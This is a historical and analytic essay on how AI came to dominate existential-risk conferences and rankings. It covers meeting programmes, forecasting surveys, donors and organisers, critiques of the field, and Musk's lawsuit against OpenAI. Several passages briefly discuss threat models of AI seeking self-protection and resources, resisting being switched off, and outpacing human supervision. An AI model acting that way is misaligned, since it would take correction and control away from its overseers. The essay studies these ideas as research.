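The best reply is that the existential risk community is very small, and a risk that gets little attention there may get a great deal elsewhere. The research on salmon in one American river cost 25 times as much as Musk's gift for AI safety. Environment ministries, aid agencies and university departments work on soil, water, climate and family planning, while by Soares's count fewer than five people worked full-time on aligning superintelligent machines in 2014. A small group that wants to do the most good has reason to look for problems that others have missed, even if those problems are not the largest.

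If Barnes was right that AI risk could get a person labelled a crackpot around 2012, fashion does not explain why researchers took it up. In any case, neither the reasons a risk attracts attention nor its neglect can show how large it is. Judging that requires estimating how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be.

On severity, Kareiva and Carranza's work counts against Kuhlemann's ranking. People notice food shortages immediately and have repeatedly responded in time. Overpopulation could still cause immense suffering, but it is hard to see how it would kill everyone, because the pressure eases as the population falls. Kuhlemann partly answers this by presenting overpopulation as a "pattern of risking", which makes other dangers worse. For example, a larger population can add to the emissions that drive climate feedbacks.

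Researchers had paid some attention to population. In May 2017 CSER's programme included a public lecture by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, "Overpopulation: A driver of Climate Change?", according to the University of Nottingham's *Risk, Uncertainty and Catastrophe Scenarios* (2017). Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued more generally, though not in reply to Kuhlemann, that considering different types of risk "needn't be a zero-sum game", because a healthy field has room for both slow and sudden disasters. This is true of ideas and of a growing field, but less so of a three-day programme or a fixed budget, where one more lecture on AI means one fewer on something else.

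Kuhlemann's criticism applies better to the Future of Life Institute's conferences, which had dropped every subject but AI, than to the two meetings where she spoke. Later work moved some way towards her view. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt (2025) reviewed how risks build up within complex systems. CSER's programme for the 2024 conference in the same Cambridge series included talks on cascading floods in the Himalayas and on how damage from climate change could hamper efforts to stop it. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp called on the field to diversify its methods and assumptions and to make its judgements more democratic.

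### The *Foresight* papers

Häggström and Catherine Rhodes of CSER edited a special issue of the journal *Foresight*, published in March 2019, with ten papers from the Gothenburg programme. Judging by the titles CSER lists, three of the ten are on AI, which is close to AI's share of the workshop's lectures.

Yampolskiy tried to predict future AI failures from past ones. In an earlier preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) had forecast that failures would become steadily more frequent and serious. (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) They thought failures of specialised systems were about as serious as failures of computer security, but that a failure of general AI could be far worse. Past accidents are good evidence for the claim about specialised systems, but they cannot directly support the claim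 about general AI, because no accident on record involved a superintelligence.

The other two AI papers examined the theory behind the warnings. Häggström discussed challenges to Omohundro and Bostrom's framework, in which almost any final goal would give a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. He found the framework useful but too uncertain to rely on without caution. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg questioned the intelligence explosion. They distinguished intelligence from the wider ability to solve problems with tools and accumulated knowledge. This wider ability has grown enormously over recorded history while human brains have changed little, and Jebari and Lundborg argued that machines would probably overtake people in it gradually.

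Three papers were about how people might survive or understand a catastrophe. David Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how much food produced without sunlight would cost and how many lives it could save. Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green considered islands as refuges. Seth Baum and thirteen co-authors compared the long-term paths that civilisation might take, including recovery after a disaster and expansion into space.

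Phil Torres proposed a framework for the greatest challenges that included environmental damage and the spread of destructive technologies alongside superintelligence. Sandberg examined what happens as computers and other processes speed up, which can leave people too little time to supervise them. The issue also included Kuhlemann's paper on "unsexy" risks.

James Miller argued that two existential risks can be better than one, if one can prevent the other. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in Oxford that AI could help with other dangers. As an invented example, suppose engineered pandemics alone carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, while superintelligence carries a 4 per cent risk but prevents all such pandemics if it goes well. If superintelligence arrives before any pandemic, the total risk falls from 10 per cent to 4. The conclusion reverses if the risk from superintelligence is above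 10 per cent, so it depends on the estimate that people disagreed about most.

Häggström and Rhodes (2019) wrote in *Guest Editorial* that the study of existential risk was not yet "established as an academic discipline in its own right". They called the 2008 Oxford conference a landmark and described the Gothenburg programme as one attempt to move towards a discipline. The author lists support their judgement that the field was not yet established. Ten of the thirteen workshop lecturers wrote or co-wrote a paper for the issue. Rhodes had helped to organise the Cambridge conference, lectured in Gothenburg and then co-edited the issue, while Denkenberger, Turchin and Matthijs Maas had papers in both journals' collections. The papers had passed peer review, but the field was so small that many of the people best qualified to judge a paper already knew its author.

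## How and why AI rose in the ranking of risks

AI was the subject of one of the twenty-one lectures at Oxford in 2008 and of a whole conference in Puerto Rico less than seven years later. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the Oxford meeting covered every kind of catastrophe, while the Puerto Rico meeting was about AI from the start. The table gives the programme shares for both kinds of meeting, with a separate column for superintelligence and the long-term future of AI, the subject of Yudkowsky's Oxford lecture.

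| Meeting | AI in any form | Superintelligence and long-term AI | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, July 2008 | 1 of 21 (5%) | 1 of 21 (5%) | Lectures, by title |
| MIT, May 2014 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | Panellists, by announced subject |
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | Three-hour sessions |
| Cambridge, December 2016 | 3 of 11 (27%) | Unclear from the titles | Recorded lectures, by title |
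| Asilomar, January 2017 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | Three-hour sessions, without the workshop for grant holders |
| Gothenburg, September 2017 | 4 of 13 (31%) | Unclear from the titles | Lectures at the open workshop, by title |

A lecture, a panellist and a three-hour session represent different amounts of attention, so small differences between rows mean little. The table omits Effective Altruism Global because the organisers scheduled nothing else during the AI panel, and counting it as one session among many would understate its prominence.

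### New AI meetings and a larger share of general ones

AI became more prominent partly because people began to hold large meetings about AI alone, and partly because it took up more of the general meetings about all risks. Only the Oxford, Cambridge and Gothenburg programmes can show whether its share of these grew. Seven of the 24 lectures in Cambridge and Gothenburg (29 per cent) were about AI, whereas at the Oxford rate about one would have been.

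These are small numbers, and one more AI lecture in Cambridge would have raised the share there by 6 percentage points. But AI's share still increases if lectures about risk in general are excluded, from one of fifteen in Oxford (7 per cent) to three of nine in Cambridge (33 per cent).

Adding the 17 talks at the AI meeting in Puerto Rico to the 24 lectures at the general meetings in Cambridge and Gothenburg would bring the AI total to 24 talks out of 41, or 59 per cent. This would double AI's apparent share, even though no organiser of a general meeting had scheduled more lectures on it.

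Meetings about AI alone had taken place before 2015, including the AAAI panel in 2009 and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) conference in 2011. Those from 2015 on were much larger and led to grants and public statements. The Future of Life Institute returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a conference on "beneficial AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people do.

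### Rankings made outside the conferences

Conference programmes reflect the choices of a few organisers, so it helps to compare them with other people's rankings. The Swedish foundation Global Challenges published the closest in time, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a month after the Puerto Rico conference. Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of FHI searched the academic literature for dangers that could end civilisation and kept those that people could do something about. They checked the list against the priorities of leading organisations and discussed it at two workshops in January 2014, one at FHI and one with financial experts in London. The workshops led them to add the collapse of the global economic and political system and to remove nothing.

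Pamlin and Armstrong gave two probabilities for each risk where they could, in most cases over the next 100 years: the chance of an event bad enough to start a chain that could end in permanent collapse or extinction, and the chance of reaching that end. For AI they gave 0 to 10 per cent for both. They gave no other risk more than 5 per cent for the first or more than 0.1 per cent for the second. They explained that with extremely intelligent AI, unlike the other dangers, "extinction is more likely than lesser impacts".

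A range of 0 to 10 per cent hardly gives AI a rank, because AI would come first by a wide margin at 10 per cent and last at 0. Pamlin and Armstrong called the figures placeholders. The list was also not independent of the conferences. Armstrong wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, while the foundation's main concerns were climate change, other environmental damage and political violence.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was much more careful. From June to October, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, estimated risks, wrote down their reasons and argued in teams. Nobody can wait until 2100 to award a prize, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Hadshar reported the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100. (Those for pathogens come from a separate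 survey after the tournament.)

| Cause, by 2100 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

Nuclear war ranks as the most likely cause of catastrophe and AI as the most likely cause of extinction, much as in the Oxford survey fourteen years earlier. The AI experts were far more worried, with median estimates of 12 per cent for an AI catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction by AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

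When asked how they would use an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers to reduce the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But in the survey after the tournament, when the superforecasters imagined having $50 billion to allocate in a world where nobody had yet spent anything, they gave nuclear risk the most. Hadshar suggests that they thought existing spending left AI underfunded. A person could therefore think nuclear war the more likely catastrophe and still choose to organise a conference on AI.

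The tournament also had weaknesses. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted the full study's finding that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Another commenter pointed out that when the researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of the probability of extinction fell by about six orders of magnitude. The estimates of experts who have thought about the subject for years would probably change less, but nobody had tested this.

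Accuracy on nearer-term questions does not settle which group to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions that had answers by 2025 and reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But across all the questions, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

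### The newest estimates

The same institute now runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, so the medians hide much of both.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent. If AI can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the median expert puts it at 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a catastrophe from any cause.

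The institute also divided each expert's AI estimate by that expert's total, which avoids the mistake of dividing one median by another. The typical expert attributed about 67 per cent of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, close to the billion-death threshold at which AI was only joint fifth in Oxford. If progress is rapid, AI's two-thirds share means it must now come first at roughly that threshold too. Given what AI has achieved in 2026, the slow scenario looks unlikely.

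Part of this rise may come from how risks are classified. Experts who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, the deaths could count as a pandemic or as an AI catastrophe. In 2008, participants had separate categories for superintelligence and engineered pandemics. Ranking AI against other technologies becomes less meaningful as AI becomes part of more of them.

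Other recent surveys have produced alarming figures that do not show where AI ranks among risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) explains that financial losses above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. The institute's panel gave a 1 per cent chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress.

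Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the risk is defined. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median 25 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with individual answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, only 40 per cent of respondents gave AI at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with 10 million deaths, so the median was below 5 per cent for a far smaller disaster.

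### How policy venues presented AI

Governments and international bodies also began to discuss AI in these years. They rarely treated it as a threat to humanity's survival, although some of the same researchers took part.

An exception, at least in its title, was *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, a panel held in Washington on 30 June 2015 by ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation. In its announcement, ITIF began with the warnings of Musk and Bill Gates, attributed their influence on the public partly to films such as *Ex Machina*, and asked whether the alarm was justified. It contrasted the warnings with the view that they were "hyperbolic nonsense" and harmful to progress. The organisers wanted the panel to discuss how policymakers should respond "to these ideas", which presents the fear itself as a possible policy problem. In Puerto Rico,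 the question had been how to make a good outcome more likely.

The White House held public workshops on AI between May and July 2016, covering law and governance, social good, the economy, and safety and control. However, the government's report that October concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

A related event at Stanford that June focused even more on practical questions. More than 300 people attended the four-hour discussion, part of an entrepreneurship summit hosted by the US government, according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence's social benefits*. Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, asked how to bring everyone into the conversation. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li asked whether AI would become a "force of destruction", but she answered that this depended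 partly on having more women in the field. Barbara Grosz, who had sat on the AAAI panel, introduced the first report of Horvitz's hundred-year study, which would cover transport, public safety and low-income communities in cities.

The ITU, which is the United Nations' telecommunications agency, and the XPRIZE Foundation held the AI for Good summit in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017) describes sixteen working sessions, none of them about superintelligence. Their subjects included hunger, education, privacy, smart cities and biased decisions. The session on disasters mentioned the "resilience of the human species", but it treated AI mainly as a tool against drought, disease and conflict, and the only danger it attributed to AI was mass unemployment.

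The hosts expected AI to eventually do the work of doctors, lawyers and engineers, and asked what this would mean for tax revenue and welfare. Bengio, Rossi, Horvitz and Russell were on the programme, and Sandberg spoke in a session about poverty. The guests overlapped with those of the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, so the difference in emphasis came mostly from the hosts. A UN agency had programmes on hunger and health that AI might improve, but none on superintelligence.

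### The extinction threshold

One explanation for AI's rise is that it ranks higher as an extinction risk than as a risk of smaller disasters. If so, its rank should rise with the number of deaths required, whoever makes the ranking. It did in the Oxford survey and among the superforecasters of 2022, and Pamlin and Armstrong gave AI the same probability range at both of their thresholds. The superforecasters are the best evidence, since few of them had ties to effective altruism.

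But the threshold alone cannot explain a change over time. Participants at the Oxford meeting, which had one lecture on AI, already ranked AI joint first with nanotechnology weapons as a risk of extinction. They also thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people. If severity had decided the programmes, nanotechnology should have risen too, but it had no lecture of its own in Cambridge and does not appear in Hadshar's tables for the 2022 tournament.

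### Technical progress

Progress in AI can explain why the rankings of the two risks diverged. Deep learning was producing visible results by 2014, whereas nobody was close to building nanotechnology weapons. If this explanation is right, AI researchers should have changed their minds when their own systems improved, and Selman said they did. Forecasters should also raise their estimates when they assume faster progress. During the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey put the chance of extinction by AI at a median of 0.225 per cent. In the survey, they put it at 1 per cent if AGI arrives by 2070. The AI experts' figure rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, but the 2026 panel showed a similar pattern.

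But FHI turned towards AI between 2009 and 2011, before most of those results, and MIRI had started in 2000. Progress in AI also does not explain why the Future of Life Institute dropped biotechnology, which was advancing quickly and in which a government had already halted dangerous experiments. People drew different conclusions from the same evidence. In 2022, superforecasters and AI experts could all see how far AI had come, but the two groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of eight.

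### Organisers and funders

If the preferences of organisers and funders explain AI's rise, AI should be prominent at conferences where people already worried about superintelligence chose the programme, and less prominent elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's conferences and the policy venues fit this pattern well. Organisers can also influence the rankings. One reader of the 2026 summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, and had recommended memos to them before the poll. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The reader's point about invitations is harder to answer, and it applies to most of the conferences of the 2010s.

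The Oxford conference is the main evidence against explaining AI's rise by the preferences of organisers and donors. Bostrom had spoken publicly about AI and existential risk in 2006, but the conference he organised in 2008 had four lectures on cosmic threats and only one on AI. His interest alone was not enough to make AI the main subject. Donors' preferences also need not compete with the other explanations, since a donor may favour AI because the possible severity of the risk and recent progress in the field seem to justify it.

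### A profession to invite

AI researchers also formed an identifiable profession, with a scientific society, large annual conferences and a few leading companies, so a meeting of 79 people in Puerto Rico could include many of those whose decisions mattered. The Future of Life Institute described its guests as the world's leading "AI builders". Nobody could have held an equivalent meeting for overpopulation, and very few people were trying to build the nanotechnology that had worried people at Oxford.

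This explains why organisers chose to hold a conference better than it explains AI's rank, since the existence of a profession should not affect a forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction. Biologists, climate scientists and nuclear physicists have professions too, but they had been discussing the dangers of their work for decades, at Asilomar in 1975 and at Pugwash. AI researchers had held one small panel on the subject and come away sceptical, so an outside organiser could change more by inviting them. By 2015, progress in AI had made them readier to listen, and Tallinn and Musk were willing to pay for the meeting and the research that followed.

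AI's larger share of the general meetings is harder to explain. The Cambridge and Gothenburg meetings took place after both the technical progress and the Puerto Rico conference, and Krakovna and Sandberg, who had a long-standing interest in AI, helped to plan them. Three general meetings are too few to separate the effect of technical progress from that of the organisers' interests.

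## Who planned, paid for and attended the meetings

If organisers' interests helped to make AI prominent, the number of separate groups of organisers matters. All seven members of the scientific committee for Asilomar in 2017 had served on the committee for Puerto Rico in 2015: Brynjolfsson, Horvitz, Norvig, Rossi, Russell, Selman and Tegmark. The other four members of the 2015 committee were Shanahan and DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman.

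The smaller 2017 committee had fewer ties to Google, which owned DeepMind. Norvig was the only member who worked for Google, compared with four of the eleven members in 2015. DeepMind's founders were still on the Asilomar programme.

Being named on a committee is weak evidence that someone did the work. Horvitz served on the scientific committee for both meetings, but the guest biographies and group photographs don't include him at either. A team of local organisers did the practical work. Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark, Aguirre, Krakovna, Richard Mallah and János Kramár were on that team for both meetings, and four of the six were founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Tegmark was the only person on both the scientific committee and the local team.

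The Cambridge meeting had its own committee of six, which also overlapped with the others. CSER lists the members as Ó hÉigeartaigh, Price, Krakovna, Catherine Rhodes, Julius Weitzdörfer and Sebastian Farquhar, who ran the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford think tank. Four of the six went to Asilomar three weeks later, and Rhodes lectured in Gothenburg that September.

Krakovna had the most roles. In January 2015 she was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard who had co-founded FLI and was helping to run its first conference. Two years later she was a safety researcher at DeepMind, had helped to plan the Cambridge meeting and lectured there, and was both an organiser and a speaker at Asilomar. She therefore worked for a leading AI company, for the charity that wanted to influence such companies, and for an academic conference on the risks. She could explain each group to the others,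 but her roles in the three did not represent three independent views.

The organisations also overlapped. Ó hÉigeartaigh was delighted that researchers and advisers of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had helped to develop the Asilomar principles. FLI had organised that work, but the centre could share the credit because its advisers had included Tegmark and Musk since 2014.

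### The donors

| Meeting | Funders and sponsors |
|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | Jaan Tallinn, with support from FLI and CSER |
| Cambridge, 2016 | Templeton World Charity Foundation, with additional support from FLI and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation |
| Asilomar, 2017 | Alexander Tamas, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy |

Tallinn had helped to found both FLI and CSER, and each supported the other's conference. He also gave money to MIRI, to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a smaller research group. He was therefore a founder of or donor to all four main organisations, and without him there would probably have been fewer meetings.

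Musk was a guest in Puerto Rico and gave his $10 million for research afterwards. He was a sponsor of the 2017 conference at Asilomar. Open Philanthropy sent one programme officer to Puerto Rico, but at Asilomar it was also a sponsor and had three staff there, including its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Another of the three, Daniel Dewey, had helped write the first draft of the 2015 open letter while at FHI, and by 2017 led Open Philanthropy's funding of technical work on the risks of advanced AI.

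Tamas is much less well known, but may have mattered earlier than either of them. He was a technology investor who, according to his biography for Asilomar, set up an AI safety fellowship with FHI in 2011. Dewey and Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI hired to work on AI in 2011 and 2012, both held posts named after him. FHI had already begun to turn towards AI in 2009, when Bostrom started his book, but Tamas's money helps explain how an institute with three salaried researchers in its early years could act on that interest.

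The Templeton World Charity Foundation had different concerns. It supports research on human purpose and "ultimate reality", and its president, Andrew Serazin, had been a malaria researcher. AI was the subject of only one of the three days at the Cambridge meeting the foundation supported. Serazin attended the Asilomar conference, but the foundation did not sponsor it. The two conferences that Tallinn helped fund were entirely about AI. Donors' interests may therefore have influenced the choice of subject, though donors also choose organisers who already share their interests.

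All five Asilomar sponsors had someone at the conference. The fifth, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a National Science Foundation research centre at MIT, was represented by its director, Tomaso Poggio. According to his biography, he had helped to start or invest in several companies, including DeepMind.

Two donors also featured prominently in the sessions on superintelligence. Tallinn gave a talk in both years, and Musk spoke in 2015 and sat on the main panel in 2017. A researcher hoping for a grant might have hesitated to tell either of them that the subject was a distraction. LeCun, Ng and Etzioni had less reason to hesitate because they ran well-funded laboratories, and their presence is the best evidence that not every guest agreed with the donors or wanted their money.

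### The guests

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) printed biographies of 77 guests for the Puerto Rico conference and 149 for Asilomar, the latter in *Participants & Attendees* (2017). The table is based on these biographies, and its count of women is inferred from names and pronouns. The fourth row counts founders, staff and regular volunteers of FHI, MIRI, CSER and FLI. It is approximate because some biographies are vague about employers.

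| Guests with biographies | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 11 of 77 (14%) | 28 of 149 (19%) |
| Google, including DeepMind | 11 (14%) | 18 (12%) |
| OpenAI | Not yet founded | 7 (5%) |
| The four risk organisations | About 20 (26%) | About 25 (17%) |
| Present at both conferences | 46 (60%) | 46 (31%) |

FLI kept the same planners for Asilomar but invited a wider range of people. Sixty per cent of the Puerto Rico guests returned, but they made up less than a third of the people at Asilomar because the second conference was almost twice as large. The four organisations' share of the guests also fell.

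The biographies are incomplete. Sam Harris, a writer on philosophy and neuroscience, and Sam Teller, who worked for Musk, appear in the 2015 photograph that the Future of Life Institute published, but have biographies only for 2017. Including them raises the number of returning guests to 48. The 2015 photograph also shows several women who have no biography, so women's share of the guests was probably a little higher than a count of the biographies gives. Larry Page, co-founder of Google, has no biography for Asilomar, although Conn names him among the attendees who missed the photograph.

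About half of the Asilomar guests did technical work on AI or computing. The others included philosophers, economists, lawyers, investors and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Few guests had worked mainly on the other great dangers. Angela Kane had been the United Nations' high representative for disarmament, and the physicist Lawrence Krauss chaired the board of sponsors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine best known for its warnings about nuclear war. The guest list made sense for a conference on AI, but with so few experts on pandemics or nuclear weapons, the group could not have judged whether AI deserved more attention than those dangers.

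None of the 2015 biographies lists an employer outside North America and Europe. By 2017 the guests included a professor from Tokyo and three people with posts in Australia. Ng worked for Baidu, a Chinese company, but no guest had a post at a university or government body in China, India, Africa or Latin America. The principles nevertheless call for superintelligence to benefit "all of humanity".

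Of the 17 speakers in Puerto Rico, only Heather Roff Perkins was a woman, and Rossi was the only woman on either scientific committee. At Asilomar, 21 of the 103 newcomers were women (20 per cent), compared with 7 of the 46 returning guests (15 per cent). Part of the imbalance came from AI research itself, which was mostly male, but the organisers had more freedom when they invited philosophers, lawyers and investors.

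Slightly more than a tenth of the voters could block a principle, so a group's share of the guests mattered. The 25 or so people from the four risk organisations could have vetoed any principle by voting together, and so could the 18 from Google. Neither group could have passed one alone, and there is no evidence that either voted as a bloc.

### Invitation-only and open meetings

The organisers of the two FLI conferences chose their guests, but outsiders could apply to Effective Altruism Global, submit papers to the Cambridge meeting or register for the open workshop in Gothenburg.

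By inviting people, FLI could bring in particular attendees, such as the heads of laboratories, who might never have applied. Confidentiality probably helped too, as Krakovna argued. But outsiders cannot check what happened, including whether the panel discussions in Puerto Rico support Soares's report of a rapid consensus there. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had let in a few journalists. The biographies from the 2017 meeting include two writers who worked for FLI and the blogger Scott Alexander, but no newspaper or television reporter.

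The open meetings produced more public criticism. Matthews's article came from a conference where journalists could report freely, and Kuhlemann told an open workshop that people who study existential risk were drawn to the wrong dangers. Guests may have made equally sharp remarks at closed meetings, but those could influence only the people in the room.

Opening up attendance did much less to change who lectured on AI. All three AI lecturers in Cambridge (Krakovna, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Walsh) were at Asilomar the next month. Three of the four in Gothenburg (Armstrong, Grace and Yampolskiy) had also been there, while Thore Husfeldt had not. The field was small, and organisers naturally invite people they have heard speak. People in this network did not all hold the same opinions, since Walsh doubted an intelligence explosion and Yampolskiy feared one. Still, a newcomer who attended all three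 meetings would have heard fewer independent experts than the programmes suggested.

### Scholarly criticism of the network

Several scholars have argued that a network like this affects what its members believe. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as a community held together by shared moral convictions as well as research. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another because a newcomer reads the forums, takes the career advice, wins a prize or grant, and then produces work that the next newcomer will read. Members also take their assumptions with them when they move into companies, universities and government.

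The careers of people at these conferences fit that description well. Dewey went from a post funded by one donor to a job distributing another donor's money, and Krakovna went from a volunteer group to DeepMind. But nearly every young field grows by recruiting students, giving prizes and placing its graduates, as molecular biology did. How a field is organised does not show that its claims are false. About four-fifths of the guests at Asilomar did not work for the four organisations or for effective altruist groups.

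The views of people outside the community are a better test. Few of the 2022 superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, but they also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, which counts against the idea that its rank is only a product of the community. However, they thought extinction by AI was much less likely than the AI experts did, and the experts more often belonged to the community. Ahmed and colleagues' argument is therefore more plausible as an explanation of how worried people are than of which risk they rank first. People who are already worried are also more likely to join the community, which could explain the gap instead.

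Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) is a criticism from inside, since Cremer had worked at FHI and Kemp worked at CSER. They argued that the most influential way of studying existential risk, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", rests on three beliefs:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits.
- Total utilitarianism is the belief that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so that more happy people make the world better.
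- Strong longtermism is the belief that effects on the distant future matter most when people decide what to do now.

Most people do not hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp therefore objected to a small, unrepresentative group deciding for everyone which catastrophes count and which drastic measures might be justified. They also reported that some senior scholars had privately told them that researchers could lose funding for criticising leading effective altruists.

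That last claim is hard to check because the scholars were anonymous, but the record of donors makes the worry reasonable. When a few people fund most of a field, researchers can become cautious without being threatened. The objection to the three beliefs is less convincing as a description of the meetings. In Gothenburg, participants openly questioned whether a good future needs as many people as possible. Nor does the case for preventing extinction depend on the three beliefs, since Carey's argument about AI works even if only people now alive count. Cremer and Kemp could answer that the beliefs still affect priorities. Someone who cares mainly about the present generation has much less reason to rank a small risk of extinction above a large risk of famine.

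Democratic control is also difficult because members of the public may know little about an unfamiliar technology, and in 2015 most would probably not have put AI on a list of dangers. But they have a right to a say about risks that others impose on them, and FLI has since moved closer to this view. Its 2025 statement made strong public support a condition for building superintelligence, which the Asilomar principles had not done.

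Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went furthest, in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these overlapping movements motivate the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the people who promise utopia through AGI and the people who warn of extinction belong to the same tradition, and both draw attention away from the harm that existing systems do. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can say in advance what it is for, and that developers should therefore build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose.

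The guest lists support part of this. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in the same years as people who warned about AI, and members of both groups later met in Puerto Rico. Yet many guests at the conferences came from ordinary academic computer science, including Bengio, Weld and Dietterich. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had already replied to an earlier version of the argument, objecting that it lumps together philosophies that contradict one another and treats shared acquaintances as a shared plan. Hughes was not a neutral critic, since he had been one of the authors at Bostrom's 2008 conference in Oxford.

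An idea's origins also cannot show whether it is true. If a superintelligence would resist being switched off, it would do so regardless of what the people who first predicted this believed about genetics. The engineering argument is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. It resembles Weld's view at Asilomar that constraints on a system matter more than its intelligence. It is also an argument against building AGI, and many of the people Gebru and Torres criticise now want to stop or delay its development too.

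These three criticisms assume that the network had real influence over AI. So do Blue and Hogan's criticism of the Asilomar model and Williams's more recent complaint that effective altruism is too close to AI companies. The founding of OpenAI is a good case for testing that assumption.

### The trial over OpenAI

OpenAI started as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference. In 2024 Musk, one of its founders, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its charitable purpose. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the founders had to explain under oath why they had set up OpenAI.

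Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of a quarrel with Page. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported his testimony that he had met Page in 2015 and found him unconcerned about the risks. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and had then called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on "an open-source non-profit".

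This is only Musk's side of the conversation. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called the story "oft-told". Musk did not invent it for the trial, because Tegmark had described a similar argument, with the same insult, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The quarrel therefore probably took place. It is less clear that it was *the* reason for founding OpenAI, since Musk had been warning about AI since 2014 and would have had grounds to distrust Google without it.

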